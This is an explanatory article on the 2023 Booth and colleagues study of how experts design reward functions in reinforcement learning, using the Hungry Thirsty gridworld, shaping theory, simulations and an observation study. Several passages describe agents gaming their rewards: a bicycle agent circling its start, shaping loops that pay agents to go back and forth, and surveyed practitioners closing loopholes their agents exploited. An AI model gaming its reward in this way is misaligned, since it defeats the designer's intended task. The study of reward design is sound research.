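# How reinforcement learning experts misdesign reward functions: the 2023 study by Booth and colleagues

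## Reward functions and how practitioners say they design them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns a larger total. The reward function is the rule that produces these numbers, and in many applications a person has to write it. Little instruction exists on how to do this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for guidance in the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, and found four paragraphs on designing a reward where no measure of success exists beforehand.

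In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how experts design reward functions. They surveyed 24 practitioners, trained agents in simulation under thousands of different reward functions, and watched 30 experts design one for a small task named Hungry Thirsty. The task is simple, but it illustrates most of what a reader needs to know about rewards.

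### The Hungry Thirsty task

Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Barto introduced the task in 2009, and Booth and colleagues modified it. The agent moves around a 4×4 or 6×6 grid, with food in one randomly chosen corner and water in another. Walls block some moves. A run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the agent can move up, down, left or right, eat, or drink.

Drinking succeeds only at the water, and eating succeeds only at the food when the agent is not thirsty. A successful meal removes hunger for a single step, so the agent has to keep eating to stay fed. A drink removes thirst, but on each later step thirst returns with a probability of 10%. The agent therefore cannot stay at the food indefinitely, because it will eventually become thirsty and be unable to eat.

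The task metric, the measure of success the designer cares about, is the number of steps out of 200 on which the agent is not hungry.

A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. A state here consists of the agent's position, whether it is hungry and whether it is thirsty. The best policy is easy to put into words. When thirsty, go to the water and drink; otherwise go to the food and eat. The learning algorithm has to find this policy from rewards alone, and it does so by looking for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

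G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In the six-by-six grid, the walk between water and food takes up to 16 steps. A reward of 1 at the end of the longest walk adds 0.85 to the return if γ is 0.99, but less than 0.03 if γ is 0.8. The discount factor is formally part of the task, but Booth and colleagues point out that practitioners tend to pick it to make learning workable, so they treat it as one more setting of the algorithm.

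In their version of the task, the reward depends only on hunger and thirst, so four numbers define any reward function: the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric can be written as [0, 0, 1, 1], which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the sum of these rewards over a run equals the metric exactly. Not every task metric translates this neatly into step-by-step rewards.

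### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and shaping

The reward function [0, 0, 1, 1] is sparse, meaning that it gives reward only for success. It matches the goal but can be slow to learn from. An untrained agent acts more or less at random. Until it happens to try to eat while it is on the food and not thirsty, every step earns zero, whether it moves towards the water or bumps into a wall. Even an agent that already walked straight from water to food would stay free of thirst over 16 steps only about 19% of the time (0.9 to the power of 16).

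Designers therefore often use dense rewards, which also score steps along the way. Singh, Lewis and Barto found that the dense function in the right-hand column performed best in a version of Hungry Thirsty without a fixed end.

| State of the agent | Task metric as a reward | Dense reward (Singh, Lewis and Barto) |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry only | 0 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty only | 1 | 1.0 |
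| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the dense reward function, an agent that is hungry and thirsty loses 0.05 per step, while one that has drunk but not eaten loses only 0.01, so drinking improves its score immediately. Many algorithms learn Hungry Thirsty faster with a dense reward like this, though they can often learn it from the sparse reward too. In other domains, a sparse reward may be nearly useless. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the example of robotics, where a reward given only for completing the task can be too rare for efficient learning.

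Reward shaping, which adds reward for helpful-looking behaviour to speed up learning, can backfire badly. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a short chain of states in which every move loses the agent 1 point and the last move, into the goal, earns 100. If the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, a move forward gains 2 and a move back still loses 1, so one step forward and one step back gain the agent 1 point. Without discounting, it gains more by going back and forth for ever than by finishing. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm had the same problem in 1998 while training an agent to ride a bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away, and it drove in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

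Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when added reward can do no such harm. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The shaping reward for going from state s to state s′ is then the discounted change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potentials in Klassen's chain rise by 3 from each state to the next, every move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but every move back now incurs a penalty of 3. The loop's total reward falls from 1 to -2.

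In general, the discounted shaping rewards over a run of n steps sum to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state), because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. The first term vanishes if the run goes on forever and discounting shrinks it to zero, or if the designer sets the potential at the end of the run to zero. Since the policy does not affect the first state, shaping then shifts the expected return of every policy from a given start by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from a positive linear rescaling, may make an inferior policy optimal unless the designer knows something more about the task.

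The four-number reward functions of Hungry Thirsty cannot express potential-based shaping. An agent would receive a potential-based bonus for quenching thirst once, when it drank, and lose it when thirst returned. In Hungry Thirsty, the agent instead receives a state's reward on every step it spends in that state. With [0, 1, 1, 1], which adds a full point for being hungry but not thirsty, the agent has no reason to leave the water, so its best policy is to stay there and drink. Smaller bonuses may leave the best policy unchanged, but no theorem guarantees this, so someone has to check.

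Sutton and Barto prefer that designers keep hints out of the reward altogether. They write that it should convey to the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". They think knowledge about good behaviour belongs in the agent's initial policy or its initial estimates of value. This approach is closely related to the potential-based shaping that Ng and colleagues proposed. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives potential-based shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with every estimate raised by Φ(s). Given the same experience, the two make identical updates. Φ(s) raises the estimates for all actions in a state equally, so both learners behave the same under almost any common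 rule for choosing actions.

Booth and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto do not strictly follow their own advice either. For an agent named Dyna-Q+, they replace the reward r with r + κ√τ, where κ is a small constant and τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the move. The extra term encourages exploration, which concerns how the agent reaches its goal rather than what the goal is. The breach is mild, because the agent adds the bonus only when it rehearses moves in its model of the environment, and the reward that defines the task does not change.

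Most shaping in practice has no such separation. Booth and colleagues describe ad hoc shaping as "typically unsafe", meaning it is likely to change which policy is best. The designer may never find out. Knox and colleagues observe that the agent learns faster, which looks like progress, while the best performance it can reach has dropped.

### What practitioners report

Knox and colleagues called the usual method "trial-and-error reward design". The designer writes a reward function, trains an agent on it, watches how the agent does, then adjusts the function and repeats the process until the result is good enough. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars, and for eight of these, the researchers told them how they had designed the reward function. All eight had used some version of this procedure, starting with a weighted sum of terms and changing the weights or the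 terms by hand until the agent learned to drive acceptably.

Booth and colleagues then surveyed practitioners outside that one application. They invited people from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities, offered a raffle for a $15 gift card, and accepted only those who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-four people completed the survey. They answered about the reward function they had designed most recently and could choose more than one answer to a question. Twelve had been working on a robotics task and eight on a gridworld.

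Twenty-two of the 24 practitioners had refined their reward function by trial and error. Fifteen had used reward shaping, six had not, and the rest gave less definite answers. The first drafts came mostly from intuition about how the agent would learn (15 people) and from reward functions that others had written (also 15). Only ten had started by specifying a performance objective for the task, as Sutton and Barto's advice implies designers should. To judge a draft, 18 looked at the trained agent's behaviour and 15 plotted some performance metric. Six plotted the return from the reward function they were revising, which is hard to compare between versions because each revision changes the units.

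Asked what had gone wrong, seven people said they had seen the agent exploit a loophole in the reward function and had closed it. Thirteen had seen performance stall at an unsatisfactory level and had changed the reward function to get the agent past the plateau. Eleven had responded to a plateau by changing the algorithm or its settings, and four reported no suboptimal behaviour. Closing a loophole corrects a faulty statement of the task. Changing the reward to get past a plateau is different, because the statement of the task may have been correct and the designer is adapting it to suit a particular learner. If nobody ticked "no" alongside a "yes", the 13 and the 11 come from at most 20 people, so at least four had changed both the reward function and the algorithm or its settings.

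A survey of 24 volunteers from four institutions cannot establish what share of practitioners design rewards by trial and error. Booth and colleagues give no response rate, and people with experiences of reward design to share may have been more likely to reply. Even if the 24 had been a random sample, the 22 who reported using trial and error would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 73% to 99%. Those 22 could have made one small correction or fifty, and some of this trial and error may be harmless. Knox and colleagues themselves accept the practice for tuning a separately defined shaping reward, or when watching the agent has changed the designer's understanding of the task. Still, the survey makes it hard to argue that trial and error is a beginner's habit. Together with the eight driving papers, it suggests that the practice is ordinary among people who publish in the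 field and work in its laboratories.

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on using a language model to write and revise reward functions, cites the survey as finding that 92% of respondents used trial and error and 89% indicated that their rewards were suboptimal. The 92% matches the counts in Booth and colleagues' appendix, but the 89% is wrong. Four of the 24 respondents reported no suboptimal behaviour, which leaves at most 20, or 83%. The question was also about the agent's behaviour after training, and a respondent who changed the learning algorithm in response to suboptimal behaviour was not necessarily finding fault with the reward.

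## Simulations: the same reward function under different algorithms and settings

A designer who revises a reward function because the agent has stopped improving may end up with one that suits only the algorithm and settings in use. Booth and colleagues ran simulations to test whether a reward function that works with one algorithm or setting still works with another.

### The definition of overfitting

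A learning context is the combination of an algorithm, its settings and an environment. A context and a reward function r together produce a trained policy, and the task metric M scores its runs. Let D be the full range of contexts of interest, and D₁ the one or few in which the designer tuned the reward. A reward function r₁ is overfit to D₁ if there is another reward function r₂ for which both of these hold:

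E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁]

E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D]

E[M | r, D] is the expected task metric when agents learn from reward function r in contexts drawn from D. A reward function r₁ is overfit if it beats another, r₂, in the contexts where the designer tuned it but loses to r₂ across the wider range of contexts. Booth and colleagues adapted this definition from supervised learning, where a model overfits if it beats a rival on the training data but does worse on data in general. They replaced the model with the reward function, and the training and test sets with learning contexts.

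A reward function can be overfit even if its best policy is exactly right for the task, because agents do not always find the best policy in the time they have. Whether a function is overfit also depends on D, which Booth and colleagues never specify. Their experiments compare two contexts at a time.

The idea that the best reward for an agent can differ from the designer's measure of success comes from Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They distinguished the reward used to train an agent from the "fitness" by which someone judges it, and defined the optimal reward function as the one under which that particular agent accumulates the most fitness. In Hungry Thirsty, fitness was the number of steps without hunger. They tried 3,240 reward functions on Q-learning agents that lived for 75,000 steps. Functions that gave zero for hunger and a positive reward for being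 fed did very poorly. The best function, the dense reward function described earlier, also penalised thirst, even though thirst is not part of the fitness measure.

Singh and colleagues tested each reward function with the learning rate and exploration rate that suited it best, chosen from a coarse grid, and kept the discount factor at 0.99. They therefore could not tell from this search how a good reward function performs when the settings change.

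### The experiments

Booth and colleagues gave each of the four rewards in Hungry Thirsty one of nine values (±1, ±0.5, ±0.1, ±0.05 or 0). They removed combinations that obviously reward staying at the water, which by their count left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents under each reward function for 2,000 runs of 200 steps. The default discount factor was 0.99, and the default learning rate, which sets how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, was 0.05. They then changed one setting at a time, either lowering the discount factor to 0.8 or 0.5, or raising the learning rate to 0.25.

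Booth and colleagues compared algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts had written in the observation study. Besides Q-learning, they tested double deep Q-networks (DDQN), which replace Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network, and two methods that adjust the policy directly, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Training one agent with a neural network took 3 to 11 minutes, too long to test thousands of reward functions. For each algorithm and reward function, they trained ten agents for 5,000 runs each.

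An agent's score is the total number of steps it spent not hungry during training. Dividing by the number of runs gives an average out of 200. The score depends on both learning speed and final skill, so an agent that masters the task halfway through training can tie with one that becomes half as good immediately and never improves. Designers care about both speed and skill, but a low score does not mean that the agent would never have learned.

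### Good with one setting, bad with another

The first hypothesis was that a reward function can be effective in one context and ineffective in another. A single example would confirm it, and Booth and colleagues found examples for every pair of contexts. One such reward function is [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], which gives a positive reward only when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty. Over 2,000 runs, agents accumulated about 12,600 fed steps (6 per run) with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 (47 per run) with a discount factor of 0.8.

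The largest of thousands of gaps could easily be due to chance, so Booth and colleagues retested nine of the most extreme cases from the Q-learning experiments. They trained 1,000 new agents in each context, and all nine gaps persisted.

Booth and colleagues do not explain the gap for [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], but the size of the penalty probably matters. An agent that never eats loses 1 point per step, and the discounted sum of these losses approaches −1/(1 − γ), which is −100 at a discount factor γ of 0.99 but only −5 at 0.8. If the agent's estimates start near zero, they must fall much further at 0.99. Until they do, the actions it has tried least look best, so it may spend much of its training wandering.

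Changing the discount factor can change which policy is best, so a drop in an agent's score need not mean that it learned badly. The best policy changed in at least one of the nine cases. With the reward function [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], agents were fed for about 50 steps per run at a discount factor of 0.99 and 5 at 0.5. This function penalises hunger alone (0.1 per step) more than hunger and thirst together (0.05). At a discount factor of 0.5, an agent that stays hungry and thirsty for ever loses 0.10 in total. On the 6×6 grid, the food is at least five steps from the water. An agent that drinks and then walks to the food loses 0.19 on the way, and even the maximum reward on every step after it arrives would add only 0.06 to its return. Its best policy is never to drink, so an agent that goes hungry has learned the behaviour that this reward function favours.

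The learning rate gives cleaner evidence, since it doesn't affect which policy is best. The gaps between learning rates are smaller but still large. The widest was for the reward function [−0.5, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], with about 14 fed steps per run at a learning rate of 0.25 and 39 at 0.05.

### Different winners in different contexts

The second hypothesis was that the best reward function in one context can be suboptimal in another. For the Q-learning settings, Booth and colleagues compared the best function in each context with the top three from another context, training 1,000 new agents for each. The context's own best function did significantly better in 16 of 18 comparisons.

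The function that had come first at the default settings, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], won nine of those 16. It also caused both exceptions by matching or beating the local winners at the other two discount factors. The table gives the average number of fed steps per run, calculated from the midpoints of the intervals in the paper's appendix.

| Setting | Winner of the original search | Fed steps with that winner | Fed steps with [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] |
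|---|---|---|---|
| Default (discount 0.99, learning rate 0.05) | [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 49 | 49 |
| Discount factor 0.8 | [−0.05, 0, 0.05, 0.5] | 44 | 54 |
| Discount factor 0.5 | [−1, −1, 0, 1] | 49 | 50 |
| Learning rate 0.25 | [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 38 | 27 |

The function that did so well, [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 and then reduced by 0.05. Every run lasts 200 steps, so the subtraction lowers every policy's return equally, and the best policy stays the same at any given discount factor.

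Singh and colleagues suggest that the subtraction helps because a Q-learning agent explores too little when its reward never drops below zero. With a small penalty for hunger, actions that don't relieve hunger soon look worse than actions the agent has not tried.

A large penalty can hurt learning. The function [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] is also a rescaled and shifted task metric, and it came third in the search at a discount factor of 0.5. At 0.99 it produced only 9 fed steps per run, against 49 for [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. The two functions have the same best policy and were run with the same algorithm and settings, so the fivefold difference must come from learning. Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) report a related result for robotics in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*. Reward-shaping methods that guarantee an unchanged best policy often performed worse in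 practice than training on the hand-designed reward alone.

The last row of the table shows a true case of overfitting. At a learning rate of 0.25, the reward function [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] yields 38 fed steps and [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] yields 27. At 0.05, they yield 44 and 49. If D consists of these two learning rates in equal parts, the first function averages 41 fed steps and the second 38. The second therefore satisfies both inequalities and is overfit to the lower learning rate, even though it represents the task perfectly.

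The best reward function differed in five of the six pairs of algorithms. The exception was PPO and A2C, which both did best with [0, 0, 1, 1], the task metric itself. Although the paper is about the risks of tuning, some version of the plain task metric was at or near the top in most of the contexts. But the right version depended on the algorithm, and choosing one is also a form of tuning.

The evidence from the algorithm comparisons is weaker because Booth and colleagues picked the winners using only ten agents per function, so luck can easily decide which of the 107 candidates comes first. In the most extreme case, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the first ten DDQN agents averaged 232,055 fed steps over 5,000 runs (46 per run), while the A2C agents averaged 107 in total. When they repeated the test 30 times, the interval for DDQN was 94,790 to 182,944, centred near 139,000 (28 per run). The midpoint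 for A2C rose to about 15,000 (3 per run). The gap is still about ninefold, but the first estimate exaggerated it.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, found the same problem in an automated search for reward functions. The top three candidates from an evolutionary search all scored lower with new random seeds, and the leader fell from 0.707 to 0.587 on a scale from 0 to 1. Metoyer interprets this as a winner's curse, meaning that when scores are noisy, the top candidates tend to have been lucky. But the finalists from a purely random search scored higher when retested.

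### How far the rankings agree

The third hypothesis was that rankings of reward functions in different contexts are uncorrelated. If so, overfitting would be common, and not just possible. Booth and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau (τ). For every pair of reward functions, one checks whether the two contexts agree on which is better. Leaving aside a correction for ties,

τ = (pairs in agreement − pairs in disagreement) / all pairs

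A τ of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means no association. Across all ten comparisons, τ ranged from −0.08 (A2C and Q-learning) to 0.25 (PPO and A2C). It was 0.11 between the two learning rates and 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8. A τ of 0.07 means the two rankings agreed on about 53.5% of pairs, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

Noise is the most important of several reasons to interpret these very low τ values cautiously. If many functions have similar true scores, their order after ten agents each is largely due to chance, and even two rankings from the same context would have a low τ. Booth and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the change of context.

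Invalid reward functions are another problem. The filter was meant to remove functions that reward being hungry but not thirsty at least as much as being fed. As the paper describes it, this rule would leave 3,996 of the 6,561 combinations, not 5,196, so either the rule or the count is misreported. Even among the 3,996, 756 functions give the highest reward for being both hungry and thirsty, so their best policy is never to drink. Such functions should rank near the bottom in all contexts, which would raise τ, but the order among them is arbitrary. Functions that are valid at one discount factor and invalid at another would lower τ, because the problem itself has changed.

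Among the algorithm comparisons, only the τ of 0.25 between PPO and A2C was statistically significant. Booth and colleagues count the low values as support for the hypothesis even where the p-values are high, but failing to detect a correlation among 107 functions does not prove its absence. The margin of error on each τ is roughly ±0.13, so a measured value of −0.01 is compatible with a true value of 0.12. Strong agreement between the measured rankings still looks unlikely. However, the 107 functions had all passed a validity check with food and water in adjacent corners. This check removed many of the worst functions, on which the algorithms would probably have agreed.

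In the Q-learning experiments, three of the four correlations were significantly above zero, so "uncorrelated" is too strong. It is safer to conclude that in this task, a ranking from one context was a poor guide to the ranking in another, and that noise caused an unknown share of the disagreement.

How far this extends to other tasks probably depends on how hard they are for the learner. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses a weaker learner on two of its benchmarks because a stronger one solves several of the robotics tasks under almost any reasonable reward. But *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) also found that the best reward weights depended on the algorithm's settings, and the best settings on the reward weights. The best weight on distance changed a lot with the settings, while the best weight on tilting hardly changed.

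### Unfair comparisons between algorithms

Researchers often compare algorithms by training them on the same reward function. If someone tuned that function while using one of the algorithms, the comparison favors that algorithm. The same problem affects ablation studies, in which researchers remove a component of an algorithm to see whether it was helping. If they tuned the reward function with the component in place, performance may fall without it only because the reward function no longer suits the algorithm. Booth and colleagues add that researchers often also measure success with the reward function, which makes the comparison even less fair.

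Tuning each algorithm's settings separately does not fully solve this, because the reward stays fixed. Booth and colleagues raise the same concern about automated methods that optimise the reward function, then freeze it while optimising everything else. They suggest optimising both together, and *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* found that this matched or beat optimising each on its own. A fairer comparison would put equal effort into tuning the reward for each algorithm and score them all on the task metric. This would be easier if researchers defined the reward twice, as Booth and colleagues propose, once to state the task and once to help the agent learn.

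The learning-rate results illustrate how much the choice of reward function can matter. A learning rate of 0.05 produces 22 more fed steps per run than a rate of 0.25 with [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], but only 5 more with [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05].

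## Thirty experts observed while designing a reward function

The simulations reveal little about how designers arrive at a reward function, so Booth and colleagues also watched 30 experts design one for Hungry Thirsty.

### The sessions

The 30 participants, from four US research universities, were 17 PhD students, 7 advanced undergraduates, 5 research master's students and 1 postdoctoral researcher. They qualified as experts if they had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth, so some may have had little practice in designing rewards.

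Each session lasted an hour and paid $40. Participants worked in an interactive notebook, where they chose the four rewards, a learning algorithm and its settings, then trained an agent. The notebook plotted the fed steps in each run and the return under the participant's own reward function, and mapped where the agent spent its time. Participants thought aloud while an experimenter took notes. They had to train at least three agents but could train the same design three times. After 55 minutes they submitted their best combination of reward function, algorithm and settings. Booth and colleagues promised to train an agent with each submission and pay a $10 bonus for the ten that performed best over all of training.

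The first 12 participants worked on the 6×6 grid. They struggled, so the other 18 got a 4×4 grid.

All but two participants tried more than one reward function, and the average was 4.1. All but one (97%) used reward shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], alone. But the bonus depended on performance during training, so participants had a reason to want fast learning, and nobody had told them that the sparse metric would be enough.

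### Valid only when food and water are close

Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward function with value iteration, a method that calculates a near-optimal policy from the known rules of the environment. This method doesn't learn by trial and error, so slow learning cannot explain a poor result. They counted a function as valid for a given layout if, over 100 test runs, its policy achieved the same number of fed steps as the policy for the task metric.

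| Submitted reward functions | 6×6 grid (12 people) | 4×4 grid (18 people) | Total (30 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid with food and water on adjacent corners | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Valid with food and water on opposite corners | 4 | 10 | 14 |

The headline figure of 53% invalid reward functions refers to the 16 people whose functions failed on opposite corners. At least 11 of them had written a function that worked on adjacent corners. They had described the task correctly for only some environments, even though the instructions said that the corners were random.

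One participant, P23, submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking is hungry but not thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step. Going to the food is worthwhile only if it earns more than staying. Each step on which the agent is fed and not thirsty earns 1.0, which is 0.5 more than staying. Thirst returns with a probability of 10% per step, so an agent that reaches the food eats about ten times on average. The last meal coincides with the return of thirst and earns only 0.5, so the total gain over staying is about 9 × 0.5 = 4.5. The agent then walks back hungry and thirsty at −0.05 per step, which is 0.55 per step worse than staying. If it becomes thirsty before it reaches the food, it has to turn back without eating.

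The table gives a rough calculation for the shortest and longest distances on the 4×4 grid. It ignores discounting and the 200-step limit.

| One trip, compared with staying at the water | Food 3 steps away | Food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the food before thirst returns | 73% | 39% |
| Result if the agent reaches the food | +2.85 | −0.45 |
| Average result if it has to turn back | −1.6 | −2.9 |
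| Average over all trips | +1.6 | −2.0 |

The trip is worth making at three steps, but at nine the agent does better by staying at the water and going hungry. On these assumptions, the break-even point lies between five and six steps, which would be hard to guess from the four numbers alone.

The validity test used each participant's own discount factor, so the result depended on both the reward function and the discount factor. Some of the 16 functions might have passed with a discount factor of 0.99. Booth and colleagues do not report how many would have passed, or how many fed steps the agent would have lost with each invalid function.

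### Scoring states by how good they look

To study how the experts had reasoned, Booth and colleagues used thematic analysis, a method for finding patterns in transcripts. They wrote a short summary of every statement, grouped the 990 summaries into 212 narrow themes, and then grouped those into 10 broad ones.

One of the narrow themes was "weighing state goodness". Twenty-five of the 30 experts (83%) said roughly that one state was best, another was worst, and the rewards should reflect this order. P28 gave −1 to the worst state, 1 to the best and −0.25 to being only hungry, then decided to "just assign some arbitrary small value" to the remaining state. P25 reasoned that not being thirsty was better than not being hungry, and submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. The best policy under P25's function is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

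Booth and colleagues call this approach myopic because it scores each state by itself, without accounting for the total reward the agent can accumulate. A reward of 0.3 is smaller than 1.0, but the agent can collect it on every step without risk.

P25's ranking makes some sense, because an agent that has just drunk can go and eat repeatedly, which puts it in a better position than one that has just eaten and become thirsty. But this is a judgement about future prospects, which the learning algorithm is supposed to work out. The ranking would have been harmless as a set of potentials for shaping, but as a reward function it rewards the agent for staying where it is.

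Only about 30% of the experts mentioned accumulation or how often the agent would visit a state, and those who did could still misjudge how the rewards would add up. P5 noticed, for example, that a heavy penalty for being hungry and thirsty would also apply to the agent on its way back to the water. P23 warned against a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, since the agent "would rather accumulate positive rewards at the water". But P23's final function contains such a reward and fails on opposite corners for that reason.

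Booth and colleagues conclude that experts wrote invalid functions mainly because they neglected accumulation. The examples make this plausible, but they do not compare the error rates of experts who did and did not mention accumulation. Of the 25 people who ranked states, at least nine still submitted a valid function, since only 16 people submitted invalid ones. Some experts may have thought about accumulation without saying so. Booth and colleagues do point to a similar result from 2015, when Knox and Stone found that non-experts were just as short-sighted when they trained agents by giving feedback.

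### Whether the experts overfit

Participants often changed the reward function, the algorithm and the settings together, which made the formal definition of overfitting hard to apply, so Booth and colleagues used a simpler measure. For every reward function a participant had tried, they trained ten agents with each of three algorithms (DDQN, PPO and A2C) at standard settings. They counted a participant as having overfit if, with at least one algorithm, a function the participant had rejected beat their final choice by at least 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 runs.

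Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid on adjacent corners, 15 (68%) had overfit by this measure. The paper's example, P20, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN (28 fed steps per run), but submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031 (0.2 per run). The two functions differ mainly in scale, since dividing the second by 100 gives [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1]. In the simulations, P20's final function was also among the nine with the widest performance gaps between PPO and A2C, so it may have been a good choice for the algorithm P20 was using.

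The measure cannot show whether a participant overfit, because it discards the participant's own algorithm and settings. Booth and colleagues never checked that the final reward function did better with that algorithm and those settings, as the formal definition of overfitting requires, so a participant who picked a bad function would also count as having overfit.

The threshold of 20,000 fed steps is also low, since it averages only 4 of the 200 steps in each of 5,000 runs. A typical participant had about three rejected functions, each tested with three algorithms, which gave about nine chances for one to score higher. The retests in the simulations showed that averages over ten agents are noisy enough for this to matter.

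An alternative measure in the appendix is less vulnerable to chance. It averages each function's score over the three algorithms before applying the same threshold, and finds that 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. P28, for instance, submitted a function that averaged 8,793 and had rejected one that averaged 35,367, or about 2 and 7 fed steps per run. The 24 appear to include the two people who had tried only one function and so could not overfit. Without them the share is 11 of 22, or half. (The appendix also implies that 24 submissions were valid on adjacent corners, where the main text counts 25.)

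Booth and colleagues asked the participants for a combination of reward function, algorithm and settings, and paid a bonus for its performance. Tailoring the reward function to the algorithm was a sensible way to win that bonus, so even a perfect measure would not have shown that the participants did anything wrong. Tailoring becomes a problem when someone else reuses the reward function with a different algorithm.

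### The role of trial and error

The study had no comparison group, so it cannot establish Booth and colleagues' claim that ad hoc trial-and-error design leads to invalid reward functions. All the experts were free to revise their reward functions, and nearly all of them did. A group that had to write a reward function from the task description, without training any agents, might have made just as many mistakes.

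Revision seems to have made little difference to validity, at least on adjacent corners. The experts tried about 123 reward functions (30 × 4.1). The paper's simulations used the 107 distinct ones that were valid on adjacent corners, so at least 87% of those tried were valid there. Of the functions the experts finally chose, 83% were valid there. It looks as if the errors came from how the experts translated the task into numbers, and trial and error didn't remove them.

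The feedback participants received was not well suited to removing errors from their reward functions. The notebook moved the food and water each time a participant trained a new agent, and kept them in place while that agent learned. If the second agent did better than the first, the new reward function might have been better, or the food might have been closer to the water. Most of the errors showed up when the food and water were on opposite corners, but only a third of the possible layouts put them there, so a participant who trained four agents had a 20% chance of never seeing such a layout. Designers on a real project would usually have more than an hour, and could test each reward function on several layouts.

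Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, for which the measure of success is known. In many applications that measure is hard to specify, and their method would not apply. They also note that their definition of overfitting ignores the order in which designers run their tests. A designer who has tested a reward function with one algorithm will probably test it next with the same algorithm and new settings, so the combinations of algorithm and settings they try are not independent.

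### Giving practitioners an alignment score

If designers misjudge how rewards add up, it might help to calculate the totals for them. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) proposed a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which can be calculated without training an agent. A person who knows the task ranks several recorded runs by quality. The designer then calculates the return of each run under a candidate reward function, which gives a second ranking. The score is Kendall's tau between the two rankings, where 1 means full agreement.

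Their example is a self-driving car. A reward function gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks it above staying parked, though most people would rank it below. The four options form six pairs, and the function matches human judgement on five of them, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

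Eleven practitioners used the alignment score on the 4×4 version of Hungry Thirsty. In each round they saw two ready-made reward functions and had to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 runs. Several of the functions were based on those from the 2023 study. When participants saw only the functions and the ranking, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the alignment scores, and to 95% with an added chart of the two rankings. They also reported a lower mental workload.

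The 65% is striking because most of the choices should have been easy. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the better function had 30 to 52 fed steps per run, while agents trained on the worse one had fewer than 2. In all 11, only the worse function gave a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty. A designer who knew to look for that mistake could have matched the success rate of those who had the score.

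Muslimani and colleagues generated the "expert" ranking from the task metric, which was also the standard for judging which reward function was better. This gave the score an advantage it would lack in practice, where an expert would take time to produce a ranking and might make mistakes. All 12 runs came from a single layout with food and water on adjacent corners, so it is unclear how well the score would detect functions that fail only at longer distances. The participants also chose between finished reward functions, which is much easier than writing one.

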